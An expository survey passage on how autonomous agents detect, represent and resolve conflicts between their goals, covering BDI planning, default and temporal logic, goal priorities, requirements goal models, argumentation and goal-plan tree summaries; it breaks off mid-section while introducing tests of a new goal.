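# How autonomous agents detect and represent conflicts between their goals

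## What it means for an agent's goals to conflict

A goal conflict occurs when pursuing or achieving one of an autonomous agent's goals prevents it from achieving another, or from achieving it as fully. The agent may be a planetary rover, a pump controller, a self-driving car or an assistant built on a language model. Work on the problem dates back at least to the early 1970s. It began in automated planning, the branch of artificial intelligence that builds programs to search for sequences of actions, and later spread to agent programming, software requirements engineering and machine learning. People in these fields use the word "conflict" for different things, so the terms need defining first.

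### Agents, goals and plans

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on its situation and its goals. *General agents contain world models* (2025) formally defines an agent as a map from the current state (or the history so far) and a goal to an action. The simplest goals in that paper, such as "be at site A within the hour", specify a set of desired states and when the agent should reach one of them.

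A plan is a way to reach a goal. Many agent programs follow the belief-desire-intention (BDI) model, in which a programmer supplies the agent's goals and a library of plans, and the agent keeps updating its beliefs about its surroundings. *Intention Progression with Temporally Extended Goals* (Yao, Alechina and Logan, 2024) describes the usual BDI plan as a series of steps, each of which is either a basic action or a subgoal that needs its own plan.

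An achievement goal is finished once its condition becomes true. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, calls such goals transient and gives the example of charging a battery to 80%. A maintenance goal is to keep a condition true throughout, such as keeping a bank balance positive, and it is never completed. In the system that Yao and colleagues built, a maintenance goal has no plan attached to it and only restricts which plans the agent may choose and how it may carry them out. A rover with the goal of keeping its battery above 10% may show no sign of that goal for days, until a plan for something else would drain the battery too far.

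### Goals as procedures and goals as conditions

Software can store a goal as a set of instructions to run (a procedural goal) or as a description of the state the agent is trying to reach (a declarative goal). In *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues (2002) used the example of a hungry cat to argue that an agent needs both.

A cat knows there is food on a table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. While it is on the chair, a human moves the chair too far from the table for the cat to make the jump. The cat makes a new plan to jump up to a shelf, walk along it, and jump down to the table. It finds food on the shelf, so it eats there and drops the rest of the plan. If the human had moved the food instead of the chair, the cat would have completed its original plan and found the table empty. An agent that stores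 only the jumping instructions cannot tell these outcomes apart, because completing the plan is not the same as getting food.

Winikoff and colleagues write a goal as Goal(s, P, f), where s is the condition the agent wants to achieve, P is a set of plans, each with a test for when it applies, and f is a condition for giving up (by default, that s has become impossible). Execution stops if and only if s or f becomes true. If a plan finishes and neither is true, the agent tries again.

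An agent needs s to check for conflicts, because a program cannot work out what two blocks of code are for and so cannot check whether their purposes are compatible. Designers of the early BDI platforms left s out because they were building for fast-changing environments and wanted to avoid lengthy deliberation. The omission persisted, and Winikoff (2011) reported in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Goal Interactions* that Jason, JACK, 2APL and many other platforms made no attempt to detect interactions between goals.

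The check needs a stored condition, but that is not enough, because two goals that look compatible may have plans that conflict. Winikoff and colleagues propose comparing subgoals too, and they distinguish unavoidable subgoals, which appear in every alternative plan for a goal, from avoidable ones, which appear in only some. The agent has to give up one of the goals if two unavoidable subgoals conflict, but if only avoidable ones do, it can look for compatible plans. They built a prototype interpreter for the goal construct, but they present the conflict reasoning as an illustration of what the construct allows and do not test how well it works. Later researchers organised the same information into goal-plan trees, which link each goal to its plans and each plan to its subgoals.

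### Five kinds of conflict

The simplest kind of conflict is logical contradiction, as when one goal is to keep the heater on and another is to keep it off. A program can detect this by comparing the two conditions, without information about batteries, terrain or plans. Winikoff and colleagues point out that GOAL, an agent programming language, lets an agent have both a condition and its opposite as goals, because the agent can achieve one, drop it, and achieve the other later. Two achievement goals with opposite conditions therefore contradict each other only if both conditions must hold at the same time. Two maintenance goals with opposite conditions cannot be satisfied one after the other in this way.

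A Mars rover may have experiments to run at two sites. It cannot be at both at once, but it can achieve both goals by driving to site A, taking its sample and then driving to site B. The goals conflict only if the plan for B moves the rover away before it has finished sampling at A. This is interference, a conflict caused by the order in which the agent carries out its plans, and better scheduling removes it. Winikoff uses almost the same example and resolves the conflict by suspending the goal that is about to move the rover until the sampling is done.

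If the same rover has only enough battery for one trip, it can still achieve either goal alone, and the two goals are still logically consistent, but it cannot complete both experiments in any order. The goals are jointly infeasible, meaning that no plan available to the agent achieves them all. Whether goals are jointly infeasible depends on what the agent can do and on what its software estimates. Yao and colleagues describe a rover that can reach either site but must recharge before going on to the other. Its second goal is to recharge at B, so it can achieve both goals if it goes to B first. A rover that finds a shorter route may also have enough fuel for an experiment it had set aside.

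Goals can also be jointly infeasible because their total resource needs exceed the supply, even if checking those needs two at a time reveals no conflict. In an example from Winikoff and colleagues, an agent has 50 units of energy and considers a new goal that needs 20. An existing goal has two required subgoals that need 25 each. A program that compares the new goal with each subgoal separately gets 45 both times and accepts the new goal, although achieving both goals takes 70 units.

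Some conflicts do not fit neatly into either category. Suppose the cat wants to eat and scratch the table at the same time, and there is food on both the table and the shelf. The goals conflict if it plans to eat at the shelf but not if it plans to eat at the table. Resolving this conflict requires a different plan, whereas the two-site rover needed only a different order.

Divergence, a conflict that arises only in certain circumstances between otherwise compatible goals, is harder to spot. The idea belongs to requirements engineering, the work of settling what a system should do before anyone builds it. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) deals with the inconsistencies that arise as engineers collect goals from many stakeholders. *Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and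 colleagues, 2016) illustrates divergence with the controller of a mine pump. The pump must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. These goals pass an ordinary consistency check because both can be satisfied if the water never rises or methane never appears. They become impossible to satisfy when high water and methane occur together. The mine may run for years before that happens, whereas the rover's operators can read its battery level today. A formula that describes the circumstances in which goals diverge is called a boundary condition.

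In a trade-off by degree, neither goal has to fail completely, but achieving more of one means achieving less of the other. Sifakis gives the example of a self-driving car whose safest route is also its slowest. Whether to count this as two goals or as one goal with two criteria is partly a matter of convention, and the conflict is the same either way. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) treats the need to optimise several criteria at once as one way in which a single goal can be complex.

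Changing one detail can change how two goals relate. Winikoff and colleagues adapt an example about a traveller with a 4 pm flight who is asked to attend a meeting. If the meeting is at the university at 2:30 and likely to run late, the traveller can do both, but only by paying for a taxi instead of the bus. If the meeting starts at 3:30 in the same place, the traveller cannot do both. If it is at the airport, the goals do not conflict, and attending costs less than it otherwise would because the traveller is going there anyway.

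### Tate's blocks

Interference has the longest history of the five. In *Interacting Goals and Their Use*, Tate (1975) discussed a three-block puzzle that he credits to Gerald Sussman's 1973 work. Block C sits on block A, and block B stands by itself. The goals are to have A on B and B on C.

STRIPS, a well-known planner of the time, treated the goals as independent and worked through them in the order given. It cleared A, put A on B, and turned to the second goal. To move B, it had to take A off again. It then put B on C and A back on B, using five actions where three would do (clear A, put B on C, put A on B). Swapping the two goals is worse, because the planner then puts B on C while C is still on top of A. In the three-action plan, the planner clears A, which is part of achieving "A on B", before it starts on "B on C". Choosing an order for whole goals is therefore not always enough,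 and the planner may have to interleave their parts.

The extra actions do little harm with blocks, since the planner can always rebuild what it took apart. Tate mentions other problems in which the damage is permanent and a planner of this type finds no solution. When a step for one goal undid another goal, his own program, INTERPLAN, first tried the goals in the opposite order. If that also failed, it moved only the offending step forward. This produced the three-action plan for the three blocks.

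Abel and Ho (2026) argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that combining good behaviour for each goal does not guarantee good behaviour for the combined goal. In their example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one in one situation, and the big cheese and a small pink one in another. Each situation has a best path, but a rat that follows the average of the two paths may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. An agent therefore has to combine the goals before it plans.

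### Explicit and learned goals

All of these examples assume that the goals are represented explicitly, meaning that each is stored as a separate, readable item that the agent's software consults. *Practical Reasoning with Norms for Autonomous Software Agents* (Shams, De Vos and colleagues, 2017) gives an example from a disaster-relief scenario, in which each goal is a set of required conditions and a value. Running a hospital requires medics to be present and water and medicines to be supplied, and has a value of 25. Organising a survivors' camp requires a secured area and a shelter, and has a value of 18.

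A trained neural network contains no list of its goals. A learned goal representation is whatever in the network's weights and activations makes it act as if it had a goal, and finding it is a research problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) state that no established method exists for reliably attributing goals to such systems. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, steer through a grid towards a goal square. In one version, the grid contained a key but no door for it to open. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves went towards it. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one passed a key, the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs.

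This agent may have a second goal of collecting keys, in conflict with the goal in its instructions, or keys may merely distract it. The instruction to reach the square is readable text, but whatever makes the model follow or stray from it is learned. Behaviour alone is weak evidence of the agent's goals. Arghal and colleagues note that an agent that keeps missing a target may lack the ability to reach it, and that an agent with the wrong goal may still behave well when that is useful to it.

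### Detecting, expressing and deciding

Detecting a conflict means establishing that one exists. Expressing it means recording which goals clash, and under what conditions, in a form that a person or another program can use. Deciding it means choosing what the agent will do. For example, a mine pump alarm that reads "goals inconsistent" detects a conflict but is of very little use to the operator. An alarm that reads "high water and methane at the same time" describes when the conflict occurs, so the operator can plan for it, but still leaves open whether the pump should run.

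Agent designers have often treated the three as one. Thangarajah, Harland and Yorke-Smith say that popular BDI systems simply drop a goal when they find that it conflicts with another, and propose adding a measure of utility so that the agent can weigh the goals. Winikoff separates detection from response in the code. One condition tests whether a goal's next action would interfere with another goal, and a separate entry specifies the response, so a programmer can change either without changing the other. Sifakis assigns the decision to what he calls a value system, which might put safety first and weigh comfort against efficiency according to the passenger's preferences.

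An agent can also resolve a conflict without detecting it. The planner that Shams and colleagues built adds up the values of the goals each plan achieves, subtracts penalties for any rules it breaks, and picks the plan with the highest total. If the winning plan leaves out the survivors' camp, that may be because no plan could achieve both goals, or because the penalties for achieving both outweighed the camp's value. The choice is the same in either case, but an operator would want to know the reason, since a conflict created by a penalty disappears if someone waives the rule.

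### The argument that some conflict is useful

Muraven (2017), in *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, argues that designers should build some conflict between goals into an agent, whereas most of this literature treats conflict as a fault to remove. People pursue many independent goals at once, and he argues that competition between these goals keeps people from irrational or damaging extremes. His companion paper, *Designing a Safe Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Agent based on Human Self-Regulation* (2017), calls the interference between goals critical to a successful agent.

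The proposed mechanism is switching between goals. In people, the suppression of rival goals weakens over time, so the longer someone pursues one goal, the more likely they are to turn to another. An artificial agent with the same feature would eventually break out of obsessive behaviour. It would also be less vulnerable to a badly written goal, because its many other goals would limit that goal's influence.

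Muraven acknowledges that such an agent is prone to distraction and to giving up. It can freeze between options, or undo its progress on one goal by working on another and waste resources while appearing to balance the two. Such agents are also hard to verify, and because their goals emerge from training, each one may need its own checks.

Muraven reports no experiment in the paper and reasons from human psychology to machines that nobody had built. The argument also doesn't establish that competing goals would hold a badly written one in check. They would do so only if the selection process gave the faulty goal modest weight, and a faulty goal with a high value would win most of the contests. Muraven considers the finished system's resistance to change a strength, and expects that removing a goal after training would probably make the system fail catastrophically. That resistance is a serious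 defect for an operator who has just discovered that one of the goals is wrong.

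## Writing conflicting goals in logic

An agent that stores its goals as conditions can use logic to work out what else it wants, but classical logic becomes useless as soon as two of the conditions contradict each other. Suppose the agent's goal base, the list of conditions it wants to achieve, contains both "take the bus" and "don't take the bus". It then follows that the agent wants to be in New York:

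1. The agent wants to take the bus, so it wants "take the bus or be in New York" to be true.
2. It also wants not to take the bus, which rules out the first half of that sentence.
3. So it wants to be in New York.

In classical logic, any condition follows from a contradiction, so an agent with a single contradiction in its goal base appears to want everything. Logicians call this explosion. A program that starts a plan whenever the plan's purpose follows from the agent's goals would then start every plan in its library.

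The simplest fix is to forbid contradictory goals. Many agent theories do so, on the grounds that an agent shouldn't pursue two logically incompatible situations at once. The GOAL language, which de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues introduced in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, allows them. Their example is an agent that wants to be at home and at the movies, though not at the same time.

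### Unconditional goals

*Goals in Conflict* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Meyer, 2009) gives two definitions of what an agent wants when its goals contradict each other. One uses propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and covers goals the agent has unconditionally. The other uses default logic and covers goals that depend on the agent's beliefs or on its other goals. Van Riemsdijk had already set out both definitions in the doctoral thesis *Cognitive Agent Programming* (2006), in a chapter also titled "Goals in Conflict".

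Gφ means that the agent has φ as a goal, and γ is the goal base. The reading that leads to explosion counts Gφ as true whenever φ follows from γ as a whole. In GOAL, Gφ is true only if φ follows from a single goal in γ and the agent does not already believe φ. Each goal in γ must also be consistent. Requiring a single goal blocks the New York argument, which has to combine two separate goals to get from step 1 to step 3, but it also blocks harmless combinations. Under this rule, an agent with separate goals to get milk and to get bread does not have the goal of getting both, so a plan labelled "get milk and bread" never starts.

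Van Riemsdijk's definition lets goals combine as long as they are consistent with each other:

> Gφ is true if and only if some subset of γ is consistent and entails φ.

Suppose a traveller has three goals: to be on time, to take the bus, and not to take the bus. The largest consistent subsets are {on time, bus} and {on time, not bus}. The traveller has every goal that at least one of these subsets entails, including the three original goals, "on time and bus", and "on time and not bus". Neither subset entails "bus and not bus" or an unrelated goal such as being in New York, so the traveller does not have those goals.

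However, some ordinary inferences fail under this definition. An agent with two goals doesn't necessarily have their conjunction as a goal, and an agent with the goals p and "if p then q" doesn't necessarily have the goal q. Suppose the goal base contains "p and r" and "(if p then q) and not r". The agent then has both p and "if p then q" as goals, but they come from goals that contradict each other about r, so no consistent set of goals in the goal base entails q. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues had stated in a 2005 paper that the inference holds under this definition, and the thesis corrects the error.

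### Conditional goals

Many goals depend on circumstances. Van Riemsdijk's thesis represents them as goal adoption rules, each made up of a condition on the agent's beliefs, a condition on its goals, and the new goal to adopt. In one example, an agent that believes it is raining has a reason to take the bus, and an agent that wants to be on time has a reason not to and might take a taxi instead.

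Default logic, which Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980, suits such rules because it deals in conclusions that hold unless something speaks against them. A default rule has the form φ : ψ₁, …, ψₙ / χ. It reads "if φ is established, and nothing established contradicts any of the ψs, conclude χ". An extension is a set of conclusions that results from applying the rules as far as they will go. Formally, a set E is an extension if it is the union of the sets E₀, E₁, E₂ and so on, where E₀ contains the known facts and

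> Eᵢ₊₁ = everything that follows from Eᵢ, plus the conclusion χ of every rule whose φ follows from Eᵢ and whose ψs are all consistent with E.

The definition of an extension E refers to E itself, so in effect one guesses a set, builds another from the rules, and checks that the two match. If the starting facts are consistent, every extension is too.

To find an agent's goals, van Riemsdijk discards the adoption rules whose belief condition is currently false and turns the rest into default rules. Goals that the agent must already have go into φ. For each goal that it must lack, the negation goes among the ψs. The new goal also goes among the ψs, so that the agent adopts it only if it is consistent with the goals already derived. Each goal in the goal base becomes a rule of the same kind with no precondition ("adopt this unless something contradicts it"), and the set of known facts stays empty.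 The definition is then:

> Relative to an extension E, Gφ is true if and only if φ follows from E.

For a traveller who believes it is raining and whose only unconditional goal is to be on time, this gives three default rules. One adds "on time", one adds "bus", and one adds "not bus" once "on time" is established. The rules have two extensions, {on time, bus} and {on time, not bus}. The table compares the results. The first three columns have all three conditions in the goal base, and the last two use the two adoption rules.

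| Is this a goal? | Classical logic | GOAL | Consistent subsets | Default logic, bus extension | Default logic, no-bus extension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Bus | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Not bus | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| On time and bus | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| On time and not bus | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Bus and not bus | yes | no | no | no | no |
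| Be in New York | yes | no | no | no | no |

Within a single extension, goals can again be combined, and their consequences are also goals. If the rain stops, the rule for the bus no longer applies and only the no-bus extension remains, even though the goal base has not changed.

Adoption rules can also separate goals that are logically consistent. In another of van Riemsdijk's examples, a thirsty agent should want coffee if it doesn't already want tea, and tea if it doesn't already want coffee. Drinking both is not a contradiction, so an agent with "tea" and "coffee" in a plain goal base would want both. The rules instead produce one extension with coffee and another with tea.

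An alternative definition drops the reference to a particular extension and counts φ as a goal if it appears in any of them. When there are no adoption rules, this gives exactly the same individual goals as the consistent-subset definition. With rules, it can make a rule's condition true without making the rule's conclusion a goal. Suppose a further rule tells the agent to get a second cup if it wants both tea and coffee. Each drink is a goal in some extension, so the rule's condition would be true, but no extension contains both, so the second cup would never become a goal.

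Default logic identifies compatible sets of goals, called extensions, and leaves the agent to choose one. There may be many, since ten unrelated contradictory pairs produce 1,024 extensions. A cautious ("sceptical") agent could keep only the goals that appear in all of them. The traveller would then keep the goal of being on time but no goal about how to get there. Van Riemsdijk prefers the "credulous" approach, in which the agent may start a plan if its goal condition holds in at least one extension and its goal is consistent with those of the plans already under way. In practice, whichever of two conflicting plans starts first prevents the other from starting. The check covers only logical consistency, so two plans that need the same money or fuel both pass.

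### Adding time

Propositional logic has no way to write that an agent wants to be at home now and at the movies later. Linear temporal logic (LTL) does. Its formulas describe a sequence of states, one for each step of the agent's run, and it adds three basic operators to "and", "or" and "not":

- ◇φ, "eventually φ", is true if φ holds now or at some later step. The goal of charging a battery to 80% is ◇(charge ≥ 80%).
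- □φ, "always φ", is true if φ holds now and at every later step. The goal of keeping the battery above 10% is □(charge > 10%).
- ○φ, "next φ", is true if φ holds at the following step. The goal of switching a mine pump off one step after methane appears is □(methane → ○ pump off), where the arrow means "if … then".

Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, use ◇φ for achievement goals and □φ for maintenance goals. They write a maintenance goal with an end point as φ U ψ, "keep φ true until ψ". For an agent that waits until φ is false and then restores it, they use □(¬φ → ◇φ), where ¬ means "not".

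A program can now distinguish real contradictions from apparent ones. Some sequence of states satisfies both ◇home and ◇¬home, since the agent can go out and come back, but none satisfies both □home and ◇¬home, since a single evening out makes □home false. LTL can also express boundary conditions, such as high water and methane occurring together in the mine.

LTL formulas describe what should happen but not what the agent can do. ◇(at site A) and ◇(at site B) are consistent even if the rover has battery for only one trip, so detecting that conflict requires a separate model of the rover's actions and how much battery they use. ◇ also sets no deadline, so a rover with the goal of eventually taking a sample meets it no matter how late it takes the sample. Any property of a sequence can in principle be a goal, but van Riemsdijk and colleagues warn that it may not be feasible to build an agent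 that can pursue it.

### Priorities

In *A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change*, Khan and Lespérance (2010) have the designer rank the goals, which settles the choice that default logic leaves open. Each goal is a temporal formula at its own numbered level, with 0 the most important. The goals may contradict each other, and the agent computes from them its chosen goals, which it will pursue.

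The agent starts with every possible future (each an infinite sequence of situations) that is consistent with what it knows. It keeps only the futures that satisfy the level-0 goal, then only those that also satisfy the level-1 goal, and so on down the list. If none of the remaining futures satisfy a goal, the agent marks that goal inactive and moves to the next one without removing any futures. A condition is a chosen goal if it is true in every future that remains at the end. At least one future always remains, so the chosen goals can't contradict each other or what the agent knows.

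Khan and Lespérance's example is an agent with the goals □BeRich at level 0, ◇GetPhD at level 1 and □BeHappy at level 2. The agent knows that getting a PhD is incompatible with always being rich and with always being happy. It keeps the futures in which it is always rich, skips the PhD because none of them contains one, and then keeps only those in which it is also always happy. If it goes bankrupt, no possible future satisfies □BeRich, so the PhD goal becomes active, and □BeHappy becomes inactive because it is incompatible with the PhD.

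The PhD goal could become active again because the agent had kept it in the list, whereas many BDI systems drop a goal when it loses a conflict. The list also records which goals the agent has given up, and comparing its levels shows which higher goals block them. *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (2022) uses the same construction for a drone whose goals include eventually reaching a given location.

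Chosen goals include side effects. If an agent chooses to have its teeth fixed and knows that this always hurts, pain is also a chosen goal, because it occurs in every remaining future. Khan and Lespérance therefore define "primary" chosen goals as those that come directly from an active level of the list, so having teeth fixed is a primary goal but the pain is not.

The ranking has to be complete, with no ties. Khan and Lespérance criticise an earlier system by Shapiro and Brewka that allowed several goals at one level. When equally ranked goals clashed, that system could resolve the clash differently from one step to the next, although nothing relevant had changed. *Computational Logic Foundations of KGP Agents* (2014) leaves ties unresolved. Its agents rank goals with a preference policy, and when two incompatible goals are each preferred and neither outranks the other, the procedure returns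 a failure symbol and selects no new goal. In the paper's example, the two goals are returning home and recharging the battery. Doing nothing is safe for an agent at a desk, but a robot with a falling battery may run out of power.

A complete ranking has its own drawbacks. The agent recomputes its choices at every step, which Khan and Lespérance concede could waste resources. It can also abandon a goal it has neither achieved nor found to be impossible, as the bankrupt agent abandons happiness. A higher goal takes priority over any number of lower ones. If being rich were incompatible with fifty lower goals, the agent would give up all fifty, because the list doesn't show how much more important one level is than the next.

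### Conflicts that the programmer declares

A logical consistency check detects only the conflicts that the formulas express, so it misses many practical ones. For example, a cleaning robot's goals of picking up waste and recharging can conflict in practice, but they are logically consistent. In *A Goal Deliberation Strategy for BDI Agent Systems*, Pokahr, Braubach and Lamersdorf let the programmer specify such conflicts directly. They built the method into Jadex, a platform for BDI agents.

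The programmer can declare that one type of goal inhibits another, and can limit how many goals of one type are active at once. In the cleaner example, keeping the battery charged inhibits every other goal, and cleaning up a known piece of waste inhibits looking for more. The programmer can also attach a test to a declaration so that it applies only to particular goals. For example, cleaning up a nearer piece of waste inhibits cleaning up one further away. The robot also has a limit of one active clean-up goal, because two pieces might be the same distance away, and then neither goal would inhibit the other.

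When a new goal arrives, the program checks whether any active goal inhibits it and whether its type has reached its limit. If the goal passes, it becomes active, and any goals it inhibits go back to being options. When an active goal ends, the program checks whether the goals it inhibited can resume. The inhibition declarations must not form a loop, because the goals in the loop could switch one another off forever.

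These checks run quickly. In an artificial test that required comparing every goal with every other, the time grew with the square of the number of goals. With more than 100 goals, the agent spent 90% of its time deciding what to pursue, but the total time for 500 goals was still under 100 milliseconds.

This approach is fast because it considers goals only two at a time and ignores their plans. Suppose the robot has enough energy for any two of three goals but not for all three. The programmer could declare that one goal inhibits another, but the robot would then obey that declaration even when the third goal was absent. The robot also can't detect a conflict that nobody anticipated. An inhibition arrow records both that two goals conflict and which should win, but not the reason for either, so someone who later fits a larger battery can't tell from the arrows which ones are out of date.

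### Evidence for and against a goal

Some goals, such as "increase customer loyalty", are too vague for a formula to capture. *Reasoning with Goal Models* (Giorgini, Mylopoulos and colleagues, 2002) represents them by recording evidence. Each goal G has four separate statements: full evidence that G is satisfied, partial evidence that it is satisfied, partial evidence that it is denied, and full evidence that it is denied. Full evidence implies partial evidence of the same kind. Evidence of satisfaction does not rule out evidence of denial, so a goal can have both without making every other statement derivable.

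Links between goals carry evidence from one to another. A goal may need all of its subgoals or any one of them. A "++" link passes on evidence at full strength, while a "+" link passes on partial evidence at most. "−−" and "−" links work the same way but turn evidence of satisfaction into evidence of denial. Links can also be one-sided. In the paper's invented model of General Motors, higher GM sales are evidence against higher Toyota sales, but poor GM sales are not evidence that Toyota is doing well.

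In that model, improving car quality has a "+" link to customer loyalty, and raising the sales price has a "−" link to it. If the company does both, the program derives partial evidence that loyalty is satisfied and partial evidence that it is denied. Giorgini and colleagues call this a weak conflict, and they call it a strong conflict when there is full evidence on both sides. The program passes these evidence labels along the links until nothing changes, which takes at most 6n + 1 rounds for n goals. Giorgini and colleagues prove that it finds everything the rules imply.

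This method shows which goal has a conflict, and the links can be followed back to its causes. The program keeps only the strongest evidence on each side, so five partial reasons to expect loyalty count the same as one, and a small price rise counts the same as a large one. The paper also includes a version that uses probabilities.

Nguyen, Sebastiani and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-Objective Reasoning with Constrained Goal Models*, list other gaps in the four-valued models. They can't distinguish essential goals from ones that would be nice to have, and they have no notion of a solution free of conflict. In the newer models, a conflict link means that two goals can't both be satisfied, as with confirming a meeting and cancelling it. Designers can also write conflicts among three or more goals. For example, arranging a meeting in under five hours is compatible with drawing up the schedule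 by hand (three hours) or with phoning the participants one by one (two hours), but not with both. A conflict link can't express that, so the designer writes a formula:

> FastSchedule → ¬(ScheduleManually ∧ CallParticipants)

where ∧ means "and". A solver then searches for a combination of goals that breaks no constraint, and Nguyen and colleagues report that it copes with models of thousands of elements. This restores strict consistency, so the solver rejects a combination that the four-valued model would merely have flagged. Designers can also attach penalties and rewards to goals, at which point numbers are doing part of the work.

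### Arguments for goals

Argumentation records why an agent has each goal, whereas priorities and inhibition arrows only determine which goal wins. *Strength And Order In Practical Reasoning* (2002) treats a goal as the conclusion of an argument, and holds that an agent is justified in adopting the goal only while the reason for it remains undefeated. Being thirsty is a reason to look for water, and having to start work at nine is a reason to get up at half past seven. On a public holiday, the reason for getting up is defeated, so the agent is no longer justified in adopting that goal.

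In the usual formal version, the designer records a set of arguments and which arguments attack which others. A set of arguments is acceptable if none of its members attacks a member and the set counter-attacks every argument that does. For the traveller, argument A is "it's raining, so take the bus" and argument B is "I must be on time, so don't take the bus". A and B attack each other, so there are two largest acceptable sets, A alone and B alone, which correspond to the two extensions in default logic.

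If we add argument C, "the buses are on strike", it attacks A. Nothing attacks C, so C is accepted and A is rejected, which leaves the traveller with B. If the traveller then learns that the strike ended yesterday, that new argument defeats C, and again neither A nor B prevails over the other. At each stage, a person can see from the arguments why the traveller has or lacks a goal, which is harder with a ranking.

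The designer still has to record which arguments attack each other. If they omit an attack between two incompatible arguments, the agent accepts both. A tie between A and B also remains until someone adds a preference or a measure of strength. Until then, a cautious agent, which accepts only the arguments found in every largest acceptable set, adopts neither goal.

### How much of one goal for another

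All these methods treat a goal mainly as something an agent either meets or fails to meet. The partial evidence in goal models is a limited exception. But Letier (2004) observes in *Reasoning about partial goal satisfaction for requirements and design engineering* that design choices often affect how fully a system meets goals such as safety, performance and usability.

*A Logic of Relative Desire* (Doyle, Shoham and Wellman, 1991) proves that a plain list of goals gives little information about how to choose between conflicting goals, if having p as a goal means that any outcome with p is at least as good as any outcome without it. A rover might have three independent goals of this kind, to collect samples A, B and C. Collecting only A is at least as good as collecting only C, because A is a goal. Collecting only C is at least as good as collecting only A and B, because C is a goal. So collecting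 only A is at least as good as collecting both A and B. The reverse is also true, because B is a goal, so one sample is exactly as good as two. However many goals there are, this definition distinguishes only total success, partial success and total failure.

Doyle and colleagues repair the definition by comparing only outcomes that are otherwise identical, so A is a goal if having it is better than lacking it when everything else stays the same. Having both samples is now better than having only one of them, but the definition doesn't rank "only A" against "only B", or "A and B" against "only C". The designer can add that A is preferable to B, but this doesn't specify how much the rover should give up to get A.

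A designer could in principle specify the trade-off between battery charge and samples by ranking every combination of the two. With 100 battery levels and 20 possible sample counts, the designer would have to rank 2,000 combinations, and each further goal multiplies that number. A numerical rule, such as counting one sample as worth two points of battery charge, replaces the whole list.

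## Detecting interference between plans while the agent is running

Two logically consistent goals can still fail when a plan for one undoes something that a plan for the other relies on. Yao and colleagues (2024) pointed out that in many BDI languages, the programmer has to foresee these clashes and write code to schedule around them. This is hard to do well because a BDI agent chooses its plans as it runs, so the programmer can't know in advance which plans will run at the same time.

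In *Detecting & Avoiding Interference Between Goals in Intelligent Agents* (2003), Thangarajah, Padgham and Winikoff moved interference detection into the agent's own software. Their method summarises what each goal needs and changes, and uses the summaries to hold back any plan that would interfere with another.

### Goal-plan trees and their conditions

A goal-plan tree has a goal at the top, with its alternative plans below it, their subgoals below them, and so on. The agent needs only one of the plans for a goal, but it has to achieve all the subgoals of the plan it picks. Thangarajah and his co-workers used a tree for a Mars rover, which Shaw, Farwer and Bordini (2008) reproduce in *Theoretical and Experimental Results on the Goal-Plan Tree Problem*. Leaving out the plans that are the only option for their subgoal, it looks like this:

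- Goal: perform a soil experiment at A
  - Plan: soil experiment
    - Subgoal: move to A
    - Subgoal: analyse the soil at A
    - Subgoal: transmit the results
      - Plan: transmit from the site
      - Plan: move close to the lander, then transmit

The programmer attaches conditions to the plans. A pre-condition must be true when a plan starts, and an in-condition must stay true while it runs. An effect is something the plan makes true. In an example from Yao, Logan and Thangarajah's *SP-MCTS-based Intention Scheduling for BDI Agents* (2014), a plan to buy groceries has the pre-condition of having money and the in-condition of being at the store. If the agent leaves the store halfway through, the plan fails.

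A preparatory effect is an effect that a later step in the same tree needs as its pre-condition. The rover moves to A, for example, only because the soil analysis has to start there. Between the rover's arrival and the start of the analysis, no running plan depends on the rover being at A, so a program that protected only the in-conditions of running plans would let a plan for another goal move the rover away.

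### Summarising a tree

For every goal and plan in the tree, the program works out which conditions will definitely occur (D) and which might, depending on the plans the agent picks (P). It does this separately for in-conditions and for effects, starting at the bottom of the tree. A plan carries out all its steps, so anything definite for one step is definite for the plan:

> D(plan) = D(step 1) ∪ D(step 2) ∪ …
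>
> P(plan) = everything else that may occur in any step

A goal needs only one of its plans, so a condition is definite for the goal only if it is definite for every plan:

> D(goal) = D(plan 1) ∩ D(plan 2) ∩ …
>
> P(goal) = everything else that may occur in any plan

Suppose the rover must stay at A while it analyses the soil, and must keep its radio in high-power mode while it transmits from the site. Near the lander, normal power is enough. The summaries are then:

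| Part of the tree | In-conditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Move to A | none | D: location = A |
| Analyse the soil | D: location = A | D: results stored |
| Transmit from the site | D: high power on | D: results sent |
| Move close to the lander, then transmit | none | D: location = lander, results sent |
| Transmit the results, by either plan | P: high power on | D: results sent. P: location = lander |
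| Whole experiment | D: location = A. P: high power on | D: location = A, results stored, results sent. P: location = lander |

Both transmission plans send the results, so "results sent" is in the intersection of their effects. Only one of them moves the rover to the lander, so that effect is potential. The last row adds up the three subgoals.

The last row deliberately covers the whole run, so it can include both A and the lander even though the rover can't be at both at once. Clement and Durfee, in *Theory for Coordinating Concurrent Hierarchical Planning Agents Using Summary Information* (1999), had already summarised the conditions that must or may apply when several agents carry out their plans together. As Yao, de Silva and Logan explain in *Reasoning about the Executability of Goal-Plan Trees*, that earlier work counts an effect as definite only if it always holds at the end, whereas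 Thangarajah and colleagues count any effect that always occurs at some point during execution. Under the earlier definition, "location = A" would not belong in D, because the rover may finish at the lander. The broader definition is the right one for detecting interference, since even a ten-minute visit to A violates a goal that needs the rover to stay at B.

### Testing a new goal

When the agent takes on a new goal, the program compares the goal's summaries with those of the goals already under way. It looks for an effect on one side that contradicts an in-condition or a preparatory effect on the other. There are three possible results, and the soil experiment can illustrate each of them:

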